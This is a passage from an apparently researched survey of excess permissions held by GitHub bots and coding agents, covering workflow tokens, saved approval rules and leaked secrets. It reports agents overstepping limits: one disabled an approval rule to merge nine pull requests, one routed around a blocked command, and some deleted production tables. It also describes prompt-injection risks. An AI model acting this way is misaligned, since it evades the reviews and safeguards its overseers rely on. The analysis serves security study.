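| Stale bot in 20 projects | Nuisance | At least write access to issues and pull requests | The same | Fewer active contributors, alongside faster reviews | No |
| Greenkeeper's false alarms | Error | At least the ability to open issues | The same, to give warnings | Wasted maintenance work | No |
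| Homebrew, 2021 | Error that an outsider could have exploited | Write access to code | The same, while merging was automatic | None beyond a harmless demonstration | Not without giving up automatic merging |
| release-drafter, 2024 | Potential hijack | `GITHUB_TOKEN` with write access | Unclear | None known; a researcher reported the flaw | Yes, if the workflow didn't need to write |
| SpotBugs workflow, 2024–2025 | Hijack | A maintainer's token that could add people to another repository | Access to its own repository at most | Theft of all the main repository's secrets | Yes |
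| reviewdog, 2025 | Hijack | A maintainer's token, stored at SpotBugs, that could write to both projects | Access to SpotBugs at most | Malicious code in an action for nearly two hours, and theft of the tj-actions token | Yes |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Hijack | A bot's token that could change code and version labels | Probably read access and permission to comment | Secrets leaked from at least 218 repositories | Yes |
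| Coinbase's agentkit, 2025 | Hijack | `GITHUB_TOKEN` with write access to everything | Probably much less | None, according to Coinbase | No, though the risk would have been smaller |
| Malicious JavaScript packages, 2026 | Hijack | `GITHUB_TOKEN` with write access to code | Unclear | Stolen secrets saved in victims' repositories | Partly; the theft itself didn't depend on write access |

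## What access coding agents have in repository workflows

Rule-based bots rarely misuse excess permissions on their own. A coding agent has no fixed set of actions, so it might use any permission granted to its job, by mistake or because of a prompt injection (planted text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction). Researchers have begun to count the projects that run agents in GitHub Actions and the limits those projects declare. None of these studies measures how many unneeded permissions the agents have.

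### From a comment to a commit

A coding agent runs its language model in a loop, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues explain in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes an action that runs such a loop inside a workflow. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* gives an example that starts when someone mentions `@claude` in a comment:

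1. A developer comments on an issue and asks Claude to fix an error in the user dashboard.
2. GitHub starts a job and creates its `GITHUB_TOKEN` with the permissions in the workflow file. The workflow passes the action a secret, the key that pays for the model.
3. The action checks that the developer has write access to the repository and isn't a bot. If either check fails, the run stops.
4. The action sends the request to the model. The model replies with a tool call, such as reading a file, and the action carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the model stops asking for tools.
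5. Claude pushes its changes and reports on them in a comment.

On a developer's machine, an agent can pause before a sensitive tool call and ask for approval. In a workflow, nobody is waiting to answer, so the maintainer must decide beforehand which tools to allow. When Anthropic's action runs from a plain written prompt, for example on a schedule, Claude can't use the shell or GitHub's interface until the maintainer lists the tools it needs.

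The example file lets the job write to code, issues and pull requests. Whether that is too much depends on the request. To answer a question about how to add authentication, Claude only has to read the code and post a comment, but to build the feature it has to change the code. The same file covers both requests, so write access to code is excess whenever someone only asks a question. In the formula *E* = *G* − *U*, an ordinary bot's program fixes *U*, while an agent's *U* changes from run to run. This also makes the excess harder to measure. Moazen and colleagues could trigger most of the conditions in an ordinary workflow and record which permissions it used, but nobody can try every request that a developer might make.

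### The app behind the action

The workflow file doesn't show all of the agent's access. By default, Anthropic's action also authenticates through a GitHub App, which has its own permissions. Anthropic's example code review workflow gives the job only read access to code, issues and pull requests, yet Claude posts its review as comments, presumably using the app's access. If so, the write permissions in the `@claude` example may be unnecessary.

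The action relies on three of the app's 13 permissions: write access to code, issues and pull requests. Installing the app grants all 13, including write access to workflow files and to repository hooks, which notify outside services of events. Anthropic uses one app for several products, and GitHub doesn't let an owner accept only some of an app's permissions. A project that uses only the action therefore grants permissions the action doesn't need. The action limits what Claude can do with these permissions, so Claude may have less excess access in each run. Anthropic explains how to create a custom app with just the three permissions, although its other products won't work with that app.

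The list has apparently grown. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Security* (2025) listed the same three permissions as in use, plus four that the company had requested for planned features. The current list has six others, although the earlier one may have left out minor read permissions. If an owner installed the app in 2025, approved the additions and still uses only the action, *G* has grown while *U* has stayed the same, which is permission creep. Nobody has reported how many owners did this.

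### Four kinds of integration

In *GHAgentCI*, the broadest survey of agents in workflows, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) began with 196,938 GitHub repositories that had at least 300 commits and recent activity, whether or not they used agents. The team cloned the repositories in early October 2026 and searched the history of every workflow file for signs of a coding agent. They found signs of one in 6,345 repositories, or about 3%. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones.

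The researchers distinguish four kinds of integration. The table shows how common each was among newly detected agent workflows.

| Integration | What the workflow contains | April–June 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor action | A step that uses an action such as Anthropic's | 73.9% | 42.1% |
| Command line | A shell command that starts an agent, such as `claude -p` or `codex exec` | 7.3% | 27.6% |
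| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A file that GitHub's compiler generates from instructions in ordinary language | 0.4% | 26.6% |
| Copilot setup file | Settings for the environment in which GitHub's Copilot agent works | 18.4% | 3.7% |

The protections a project gets by default depend on how it integrates the agent. Anthropic's action checks who mentioned `@claude`, but a maintainer who starts the agent with a shell command has to add an equivalent check. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent's job has read-only access by default, and a separate job makes any changes. The setup file doesn't start an agent.

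Agents also need a way to pay for the model, which can mean storing another long-lived credential. According to the newsletter Main Branch, running Copilot's command-line program in a workflow used to require storing a personal access token as a secret. The program can now use the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN`, with a permission that covers only requests to Copilot. GitHub recommends the same method for Agentic Workflows in organisations that subscribe to Copilot. This removes one reason to store the kind of token that the attacker stole from SpotBugs, reviewdog and tj-actions.

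### Which safeguards the files declare

Ogenrwot and colleagues examined the safeguards in 9,265 current agent workflows. They inferred that 38% mainly review code and 34% sort issues and pull requests, while only 6% mainly write code. Most of the agents therefore probably need to post comments or add labels, but not change code.

Among workflows that start from an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% declare permissions for the token. The other 81% use the project's default permissions. Restricting who can trigger a workflow doesn't help if a maintainer asks the agent to investigate a stranger's bug report that contains a prompt injection, because the maintainer is allowed to start the run. Narrow token permissions would limit the damage.

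The 19% figure may be too low. The researchers don't specify whether they counted permissions that a file sets for a single job. Anthropic's `@claude` example sets permissions this way, and Anthropic tells users to copy a workflow file into their repositories. If the researchers counted only permissions set for the whole workflow, they would have missed any copies that do the same as the example. As with ordinary workflows, even a correct count wouldn't show how narrow the declared permissions are.

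Workflows that run on a schedule or that someone starts by hand show the opposite pattern, with more of them declaring permissions and fewer restricting who can trigger them. Restrictions matter less there because a stranger can't trigger a scheduled run by posting a comment. GitHub Agentic Workflows may explain some of the difference in permissions, since its compiler writes permission lines into the files it generates.

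The riskiest trigger in the survey is `pull_request_target`, which can give a job access to the repository's secrets even when the pull request comes from an outsider's fork. Of the 327 agent workflows that used it, only 55% restricted who could trigger them. Some of the other 45% may still be protected, because Anthropic's action checks for write access even when the workflow file sets no restriction.

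Maintainers often leave the rest of the agent's setup at its defaults too. Only 24% of the vendor actions in issue and comment workflows were fixed to an exact version, a practice that would have protected a project from the moved labels in the tj-actions attack. Of 1,120 source files for GitHub Agentic Workflows, 51% set their own network rules and 2.7% explicitly configured a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. GitHub isolates and firewalls these agents by default, so those without an explicit sandbox setting don't necessarily run unconfined.

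The researchers checked a sample of their search tool's matches by hand. They confirmed 96% of the vendor actions and 99% of the GitHub Agentic Workflows, but only 82% of the shell commands, because some just installed an agent or mentioned its name. The tool can also miss an agent that runs inside another action. The survey left out small and inactive repositories, and it covers what files declare, not what agents did when they ran.

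### How maintainers write and change an agent's instructions

A source file for GitHub Agentic Workflows begins with configuration that sets the triggers, permissions and tools, followed by written instructions for the agent. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) studied 1,248 of these files from 276 repositories. The median file had 557 words of instructions.

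In one example, a workflow from the kubestellar project adds a label to an issue when someone assigns the issue to Copilot. The configuration gives the workflow write access to issues and lets it request up to three labels. The agent probably doesn't need the write access, because in GitHub's design a separate job applies the labels.

The researchers classified the instructions in 288 files. 77% of the files set boundaries on the agent's work, such as which files or actions it may touch, but only 9.4% (27 files) dealt with prompt injection. One of those 27, from Microsoft's Azure, tells the agent to treat text in issues and comments as untrusted and never to follow arbitrary instructions in it.

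The other 91% still have some protection, because GitHub checks every agent's output and the configuration can also set limits. The researchers read only the instructions, so they didn't count either of these. An agent may not follow a written instruction to post at most one comment, but the system enforces a limit of one set in the configuration. The workflow that Khelifi and colleagues use as an example, from Microsoft's ASP.NET Core project, has both the instruction and the enforced limit.

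The researchers followed 348 of these workflow files for four months and found that maintainers were still updating 78% of them in the fourth month. This figure doesn't represent all agent workflows, because the sample included only files whose first and last changes were at least 120 days apart, which excluded any that maintainers wrote once and never changed.

Edits that changed only the configuration rose from 37% of changes in the first month to 72% in the fourth. The researchers suggest that maintainers were adjusting schedules, permissions and tools while the task stayed the same. Permission creep could appear in these edits, but the study didn't separate permissions from other settings or check whether access grew.

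Projects can also inherit permission changes from other repositories. Of 365 projects that used GitHub Agentic Workflows, 108 (30%) took at least one source file from another repository. If the file's owner adds a permission, a maintainer who regenerates the workflow without reading the new version may grant it unknowingly. Khelifi and colleagues advise maintainers to treat such files like any other outside dependency and to check for new permissions before regenerating.

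These files could provide a better test of permission creep than ordinary workflow files, because an Agentic Workflow is read-only unless its file grants more, regardless of the project's hidden default. GHAgentCI records the permissions and tools in 36,660 versions of these files from 506 repositories. A researcher could calculate *G* for each version and check whether it grew faster than the agent's task required.

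### What the run logs add

*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents records of 4.1 million runs by 25,014 GitHub Agentic Workflows, along with 562,877 usable logs from a 90-day period. The paper reports no statistics on permissions, but its data show that a rare trigger can account for a lot of activity. Only 59 workflows had logs from `pull_request_target`, and they produced 13% of all the logs.

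The researchers also describe a few cases in which an agent was refused something. In one, an agent that was sorting issues tried to publish its summary with a shell command. A rule blocked the command, so the agent said it would "use a different approach" and published the summary another way. This did no harm, since publishing the summary was its task. But blocking one tool may not prevent an action if the agent can use another tool to do the same thing.

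In another case, an agent in Azure's developer tools repository drafted new instructions for Copilot but couldn't open a pull request because of the repository's settings. It saved its changes on a branch and opened an issue instead, and a maintainer later refined and merged the work. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes this fallback as the default when a project doesn't allow workflows to create pull requests.

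### What remains after a project drops its agent

Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of repositories that adopt agent workflows remove them all within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. The estimate allows for repositories that adopted agents too recently to have a full year of history. It leaves out 174 repositories that removed their workflows on the day they added them.

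Some of these removals were part of the same decision. For example, Pulumi, which makes tools for managing cloud services, removed the Copilot setup files from 33 of its repositories together. A project would also appear to have abandoned its agent if it had moved the agent into a shared workflow in another repository.

Deleting the workflow file ends the permissions of its `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but other access can remain. To remove its action, Anthropic says to delete the workflow files, delete the stored secrets, and uninstall the app if no other Claude product needs it. A key deleted from GitHub keeps working until someone cancels it with Anthropic. If a maintainer deletes only the workflow file, the app stays installed with its 13 permissions, even if nothing else uses it. GHAgentCI can't show how often this happens, because a repository's history doesn't record which apps are installed.

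### Whether agents can merge

A token that can write to code can usually also merge pull requests, unless the project's rules prevent it. Agents seem to do this rarely. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests involving five coding agents, mostly from mid-2025. Cursor, Devin and Copilot started at least 96% of their own pull requests, but automated accounts made only 54 merges across all five agents.

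A person had reviewed the change first in 33 of those 54 cases, so the automation was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. Chung and Hassan treat 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided on their own, because a maintainer may have told GitHub to merge once the tests passed.

That limit applies only to merges by accounts the researchers could recognise as automated. They looked for GitHub's bot label or for names containing words such as "copilot" or "claude". If an agent merged through a developer's account, they counted the merge as human.

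*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup whose agents worked through the staff's own GitHub accounts. Manji, the technical lead, compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. Over about three weeks, GitHub attributed 317 merges to Manji, but agents had given the command for 262 of them and had set up automatic merging for another 24.

The startup required someone other than the author to approve every change to its main branch. From 3 October to 16 October 2026, the only valid approval on 71 of 263 merges was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. The account could also change the rules. On 25 September an agent switched off the approval rule for administrators, and it and its helpers merged nine pull requests before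 switching the rule back on. This evidence comes from one small company that used agents unusually heavily and ran them under the developer's account rather than with a workflow's token.

Larger datasets show how often the same account opens and merges a pull request, but not who was using it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of people's. They warn that this may limit independent oversight. Many of the ag
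ents' cases could be developers merging work they had asked an agent to do. OpenAI's Codex produced most of the agents' pull requests, and according to Chung and Hassan, people usually start Codex's pull requests.

GitHub has since given agents ways to merge and approve pull requests. *Safe Outputs* describes an experimental option that lets an Agentic Workflow merge a pull request that passes a set of checks. When GitHub introduced the option, it could not be used to merge into a repository's default branch. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval can count towards the reviews a project requires. This feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If a project requires only one review and turns the feature on, an agent's change could meet the requirement without a person having read it.

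### Comparison with ordinary automation

Three of the agent figures have rough equivalents in earlier research.

| Measure | Agents | Ordinary automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows that declare token permissions | 19% of those that start from issues or comments | 25% in Huang and Lin's 2024 data; 32% in the larger sample of Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues |
| Pull requests that automation merged | 0.2% of closed pull requests | 8.17% of Dependabot's, merged by outside tools |
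| Projects that removed the automation | An estimated 44% of repositories within a year | 11.3% removed Dependabot's configuration |

The removal rates are the least comparable because the Dependabot sample left out projects that stopped using the bot early, whereas GHAgentCI includes repositories that tried an agent for a few days.

The merge rates also cover different kinds of work, because Dependabot only updates libraries, while an agent may change anything. The 0.2% figure may be far too low, since agents can merge through people's accounts.

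The ordinary samples for permissions include every kind of trigger, while the 19% comes only from issue and comment workflows, which declare permissions less often than scheduled ones. The figures therefore don't show that maintainers are more careless with agents. An agent may also act through an app whose access the workflow file doesn't control, in which case adding a `permissions` field might not limit it. But if the agent uses the job's token, a broad default is more dangerous than it would be for a labelling bot, because a stranger's comment could lead the agent to use that access.

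## Standing approvals given to agents on developers' machines

A coding agent that a developer starts on their own computer inherits the developer's access, so its granted permissions, *G*, initially cover nearly everything the developer can do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have to rely on the operating system's permissions, which don't offer fine-grained control.

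In practice, the main limit on an agent is often that it has to ask the developer for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs most shell commands, and the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that this answer saves a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. Claude Code then runs any command that matches the rule without asking, even in later sessions. The rule may be one exact command or a pattern such as `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for whatever comes next. GitHub's Copilot command-line program and OpenAI's Codex also let developers approve actions for a whole session or longer.

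### What a saved rule covers

Suppose a developer keeps a recipe website in a GitHub repository, and the site updates whenever the `main` branch changes. The developer asks an agent to tidy up a draft. The agent asks to run `git push origin draft`, which uploads the draft branch. When the developer chooses not to be asked again, the agent saves the rule `git push *`.

Three weeks later, the developer asks the agent to fix a spelling mistake on `main`, planning to check the page before publishing it. The agent fixes the mistake and runs `git push origin main`. The command matches the rule, so it runs without a permission prompt and the page goes live. This does no harm, but the developer had only meant to approve uploading drafts.

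The security company UpGuard (2026) points out that an agent with broad rules in a personal project may also be able to change any of the user's other repositories, because its commands use the same login. The rules don't expire when the task ends. Lakera, another security company, describes a saved approval as a permanent entry in the file.

Like any standing approval, the rule gave the agent more autonomy but left its permissions unchanged. The subtraction in *E* = *G* − *U* can also be applied to what an agent may do without asking. Let *A* be the set of actions the agent may take without asking, and *W* the set the developer wants it to take without asking for the current task. *A* − *W* was empty before the developer saved the rule, and afterwards it included publishing the website. It grows whenever a developer saves a rule broader than the task or leaves a rule in place after finishing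 its task.

Saved approvals fit the definition of permission creep more closely than a generous first grant, such as a workflow's permissive default, because they can keep growing while the first grant can stay the same size for years. The generous first grant may still be much more dangerous than a few saved rules.

### Broad rules in published files

UpGuard collected 18,470 different copies of Claude Code's local settings file from public GitHub repositories and counted the rules in them.

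| What the agent could do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with `find`, which can also run other programs | 29.0% |
| Delete files with `rm` | 22.2% |
| Contact any web address with `curl` | 21.3% |
| Upload commits with `git push` | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program with Node.js | 14.4% |
| Start a new shell and run any command in it | 2.6% |

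Some of these rules allow much more than their names suggest. A developer who approves a file search with `find` may not know that one of its options can run any other command. A rule for all Python programs is broader still, because the agent can write a program that deletes files or contacts websites, so refusing to save a rule for `rm` then makes little difference.

UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience ahead of long-term security. Its counts show that broad rules are common, but not whether the developers needed them. A developer who fetches pages from dozens of sites might reasonably allow `curl` for all of them. The files also don't show whether Claude Code offered each rule, the developer wrote it by hand, or the developer copied it from someone else's list.

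Only 1.1% of the files had any deny rules, which forbid an action outright. Some teams may have put deny rules in the project's shared settings file, which UpGuard didn't examine.

These files are not a random sample. Claude Code normally tells Git on the developer's computer to ignore the local file, so many of the copies were probably published by accident, and the people who published them may be less careful than most. But developers who switch off permission prompts have no reason to save rules, so the sample may also miss some of the people who give their agents the most freedom.

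### Passwords saved inside rules

A rule for one exact command gives the agent very little extra freedom. But if the command contains a password, Claude Code can save the password with the rule. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 public copies of the local settings file. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 different secrets.

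Apiiro's total is larger, at 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, but 1,160 of these were not in current approval rules. They came from older versions of files, shared settings files and transcripts of agents' conversations, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

The 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm (the main index of JavaScript packages). Apiiro counted a value as a secret if an AI reviewer agreed and the value either matched a known key format or was a password or token next to the address of a public server. The company didn't test whether the secrets worked, but one organisation it contacted confirmed that its key had been live.

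Publishing a working password is permission creep in the strict sense, because it extends existing access to new holders. The agent's own access stays the same, but anyone who finds the file can now use the database. In half of the repositories with a secret in the current file, the secret had been there for at least 217 days.

By April, Lakera had found live credentials in some of these files. UpGuard had presumed in January that developers published them because they contained no credentials. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. About one in 13 of those files (33) contained live credentials. Apiiro's rate is much lower, but the two companies searched different places, so the difference doesn't show that developers became more careful.

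Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied to Apiiro that the leaks happened when people created the files by hand and added them to their repositories. But in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit that changed the file listed Claude as a co-author, which suggests that Claude was often involved. This doesn't show whether Claude or the developer decided to include the file.

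According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), someone had reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, but an automatic process closed this and later reports without a fix. Cherny said the team was now looking for ways to prevent the problem. He recommended auto mode, in which a classifier handles routine requests so developers don't have to maintain lists of rules. When another commenter pointed out that auto mode could still save sensitive commands, Cherny agreed that this needed attention.

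Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, advises developers to approve patterns instead of exact commands. This keeps passwords out of the saved approvals but lets the agent do more without asking. Cornelißen also suggests replacing the password in the command with the name of a variable stored elsewhere, which avoids the trade-off because the developer can then save an exact rule without the password.

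### Whether saved rules accumulate

Neither UpGuard nor Apiiro tracked how the number of rules changed over time. UpGuard examined one collection of files. Apiiro searched older versions for secrets but doesn't seem to have counted how many rules developers added or removed.

The nearest evidence that approvals build up over time is file size. Cornelißen reports Apiiro's finding that one in ten files over 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Cornelißen attributes this to rules building up the longer someone uses Claude Code and dismisses its questions. This is plausible, but size is a poor measure of age. A developer could fill a large file in one busy week or paste in a long list on the first day. A file with more saved commands also has more chances to contain a password, however quickly it grew.

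Researchers could test whether standing approvals accumulate by using files that are already public. Git keeps every committed version of a file with its date, so they could count the rules in each version and check whether developers ever remove any. Files with only one committed version would be no use, and the rest would not be a random sample, but this would be the first direct measurement of accumulation.

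### How developers answer the questions

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default.

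Of the developers surveyed, 77% said they were more careful when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98% said they were more willing to grant read-only access. Developers also cared about whether a request fitted the task. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the developer didn't want.

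Experience seems to lead to more approvals through both trust and habit. Some interviewees became more willing to grant permissions as they got to know an agent, and 57% of survey respondents said they were more likely to approve requests from a tool or vendor they trusted. Habit also made people less cautious: 34% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee who had worried about permissions at first stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

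It's hard to tell trust from habit by looking at what people approve. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, but that may be because most requests are reasonable. They argue that a tool shouldn't take repeated approval as proof that the developer wants to approve the same thing in future, because the developer may be tired or facing a deadline. UpGuard, by contrast, thinks a tool can reasonably learn from repeated approvals, as long as the resulting rule isn't too broad. If Salerno and colleagues are right, Claude Code may offer to save a rule just when the developer has stopped reading the requests.

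Experience can also make people more careful. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers and found that some had begun restricting their agents' permissions on their own, without support from their tools or employers. One interviewee became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

The survey doesn't establish that developers grant agents more permissions as they gain experience. Respondents described their own behaviour only once, the question about trust combined experience with a vendor's reputation, and the survey didn't count the rules they had saved. People also may not follow the limits they describe. In the survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but the developers in Apiiro's sample had approved commands containing passwords. These were different groups of people, so the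 comparison is only suggestive.

### An experiment with rules written in advance

One possible remedy is to ask people for their rules before the agent starts work, when they aren't in the middle of a task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people in the United States. The study excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, so its results may not apply to developers.

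Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and other errands. The assistant tried to take 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, while the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant:

- **Approving every action:** the participant allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
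- **Review by a model:** a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached.
- **Writing rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

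| Result | Approving every action | Review by a model | Writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions about overreach answered yes | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

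Most of the overreach that went ahead did so because participants approved it when the assistant asked, not because they had written careless rules. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". The "allow" rules let 15 overreach actions through, and participants approved the other 133 when asked. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

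It isn't clear why people who had written rules said yes more often. They saw a question only if they had chosen "ask" for that category, so the approval rates don't come from identical groups. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment. The result was similar without them, although that left only 16 people in the group.

UpGuard's files contain many rules that allow actions and almost none that forbid them, a very different pattern from Yan's experiment. The people and tasks differ, but how each system presents the choice of rules may also matter. Yan's participants saw "allow", "ask" and "never" side by side before any work began. Claude Code offers to save an approval during a task, but a developer who wants a deny rule generally has to add it to the settings. An experiment could offer developers the same rules before or during a task and compare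 which ones they save. It would need to include more than Yan's 18 actions to show whether fatigue changes their choices.

### Comparison with fatigue over bots

Developers who click through an agent's questions, like maintainers who tire of Dependabot's pull requests, see so many similar requests that they stop reading them closely. Automating the answer then seems to make little difference.

A maintainer can usually ignore a bot's pull request for a week, while the project keeps its old library and other work continues. An agent's question can hold up the task the developer has just given it, so ignoring the question is safe but leaves the work unfinished. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Maintainers who are tired of a bot's requests may therefore ignore them or approve them, while an agent's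 questions probably put more pressure on people to say yes.

The interruption is also useful because the developer knows what they asked for and may notice when a request doesn't fit. In the survey, 64% of respondents said they check unexpected requests more carefully. By contrast, a maintainer looking at a library update may know very little about the new code.

Standing approvals also take less effort to set up than automatic merging, which may require another program with write access. A developer can save an approval with one click, without creating a new credential. Other maintainers can often see the configuration for automatic merging, but a standing approval is normally stored in a file on the developer's computer, so the rest of the team may never see it. Even the developer can lose track of saved approvals, and one interviewee wanted a permanent place to check which permissions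 were active.

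## What the bot findings predict about coding agents

Nobody has measured how much unneeded access coding agents hold in GitHub projects, so for now any prediction has to start from the research on bots. The inference has four premises:

1. Automation tends to keep the access it gets by default.
2. Coding agents get their access from the same people and by the same routes as bots.
3. People who have too much to review hand over autonomy.
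4. When automation goes wrong, the permissions it holds limit how much harm it can do.

If all four are true, agents will hold excess permission, and the harm from their failures will grow with it.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) makes this argument briefly. It cites the finding that 99.8% of workflows were over-privileged as evidence that people rarely achieve least privilege, then explains why agents make it harder. The 2023 run logs from popular projects are better evidence that people rarely achieve it, because the 99.8% figure rests on assumptions about what the tokens could do.

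The premises don't fully support the conclusion about harm. Doubling a program's permissions raises the maximum harm it could do, but may not change what it actually does. The argument also doesn't imply permission creep, because agents could get all their excess permissions on the first day.

### Whether maintainers keep the default

Maintainers sometimes go back and limit access. Huang and Lin found that the share of workflows with a `permissions` field rose from 15% to 25% in under two years. If that continues, maintainers may be adding agents to projects where they already restrict tokens routinely.

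Declaring permissions isn't a widespread habit yet, since 81% of the agent workflows that start from an issue or comment appear to declare none.

A more serious difficulty is that keeping the default leads to excess permissions only where the default is broad. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which start read-only, now make up more than a quarter of newly detected agent workflows. If maintainers leave these settings alone, as they did in older workflows that had too much access, many new agents will stay close to least privilege.

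Some tasks require more than the default access. When an agent has to work across repositories, GitHub tells users to store a personal access token or an app's token as a secret. Bots use the same types of credentials.

### Agents that run as their users

Unlike most bots, an agent can also get access by running as its developer. We can't tell from studies of workflow tokens how much access such an agent has.

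A December 2025 outage at Amazon shows the difficulty. It disrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account and blames user error. It says the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customers inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected".

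Amazon may be right that the same role could have caused the same trouble with any tool, but that doesn't count against the prediction. If Kiro did delete the environment, it did so with an engineer's excess permission, which no survey of bots would have counted.

Such inherited access can also extend to a company's internal code. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the security startup Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account. The employee's environment for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was connected to the company's internal monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects. Hacktron's researchers opened one harmless pull request there and stopped. Plumb adds that GitHub's read permissions apply to a whole repository, so even carefully granted access to a monorepo lets an agent read all of its code.

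Because coding agents run as the user, the percentages for bots shouldn't be applied to them. But agents still have more permissions than they need, and their excess is probably larger than that of bots, because a developer's access has to cover everything in the job while the agent is usually doing one task.

### Dropping the tool instead

Overloaded people can also remove the tool instead of giving it more autonomy. About 11% of the Dependabot projects did this, and an estimated 44% of repositories that adopt agent workflows remove them within a year. These removals could leave the most overwhelmed projects with no agent.

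Removing a bot or agent doesn't always end the automation or the access. Most of the projects that dropped Dependabot moved to another update tool, and deleting an agent's workflow file doesn't uninstall its app. The removal figures also don't include reasons, so it's unclear how many projects dropped their agents because of overload.

Some people do respond to interruptions as the argument predicts. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who turned off their agents' permission prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that could reach the company's production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing. Nothing in the setup would have stopped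 the agents from deleting an important table.

The paper presents this as an illustration, not an estimate of how common such setups are. Turning off the prompts increased the agents' autonomy but not their excess permission.

A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that some overloaded people give their agents more autonomy and others stop using them. If the more cautious people tend to stop, the remaining users may be more permissive than average, but nobody has checked.

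### Harm from reading alone

An agent with read-only access can still do damage by disclosing what it reads. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from people who may be malicious, and can send information out, even if only by commenting on a public issue.

The formula *E* = *G* − *U* misses risks that come from combining necessary permissions. Suppose an agent's job is to answer public questions using a private manual. It needs to read the manual and post comments, so neither permission is excess and *E* is empty. A stranger could still get it to post a page that should stay private. Least privilege can't prevent this because the agent needs both permissions.

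An agent's permissions still limit the harm it can do, provided one counts all of them. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the system to do, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. This can be much more than the workflow file lists.

Some evidence suggests that the worst failures occur when agents have write access. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures from the issue trackers of coding tools and rated 326 of them high or critical. The failures occurred in ordinary use, without an attacker. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or configuring a system, tasks that require it to make changes. The study didn't count successful runs, so it can't establish that these tasks are riskier. Developers may use agents for them most often.
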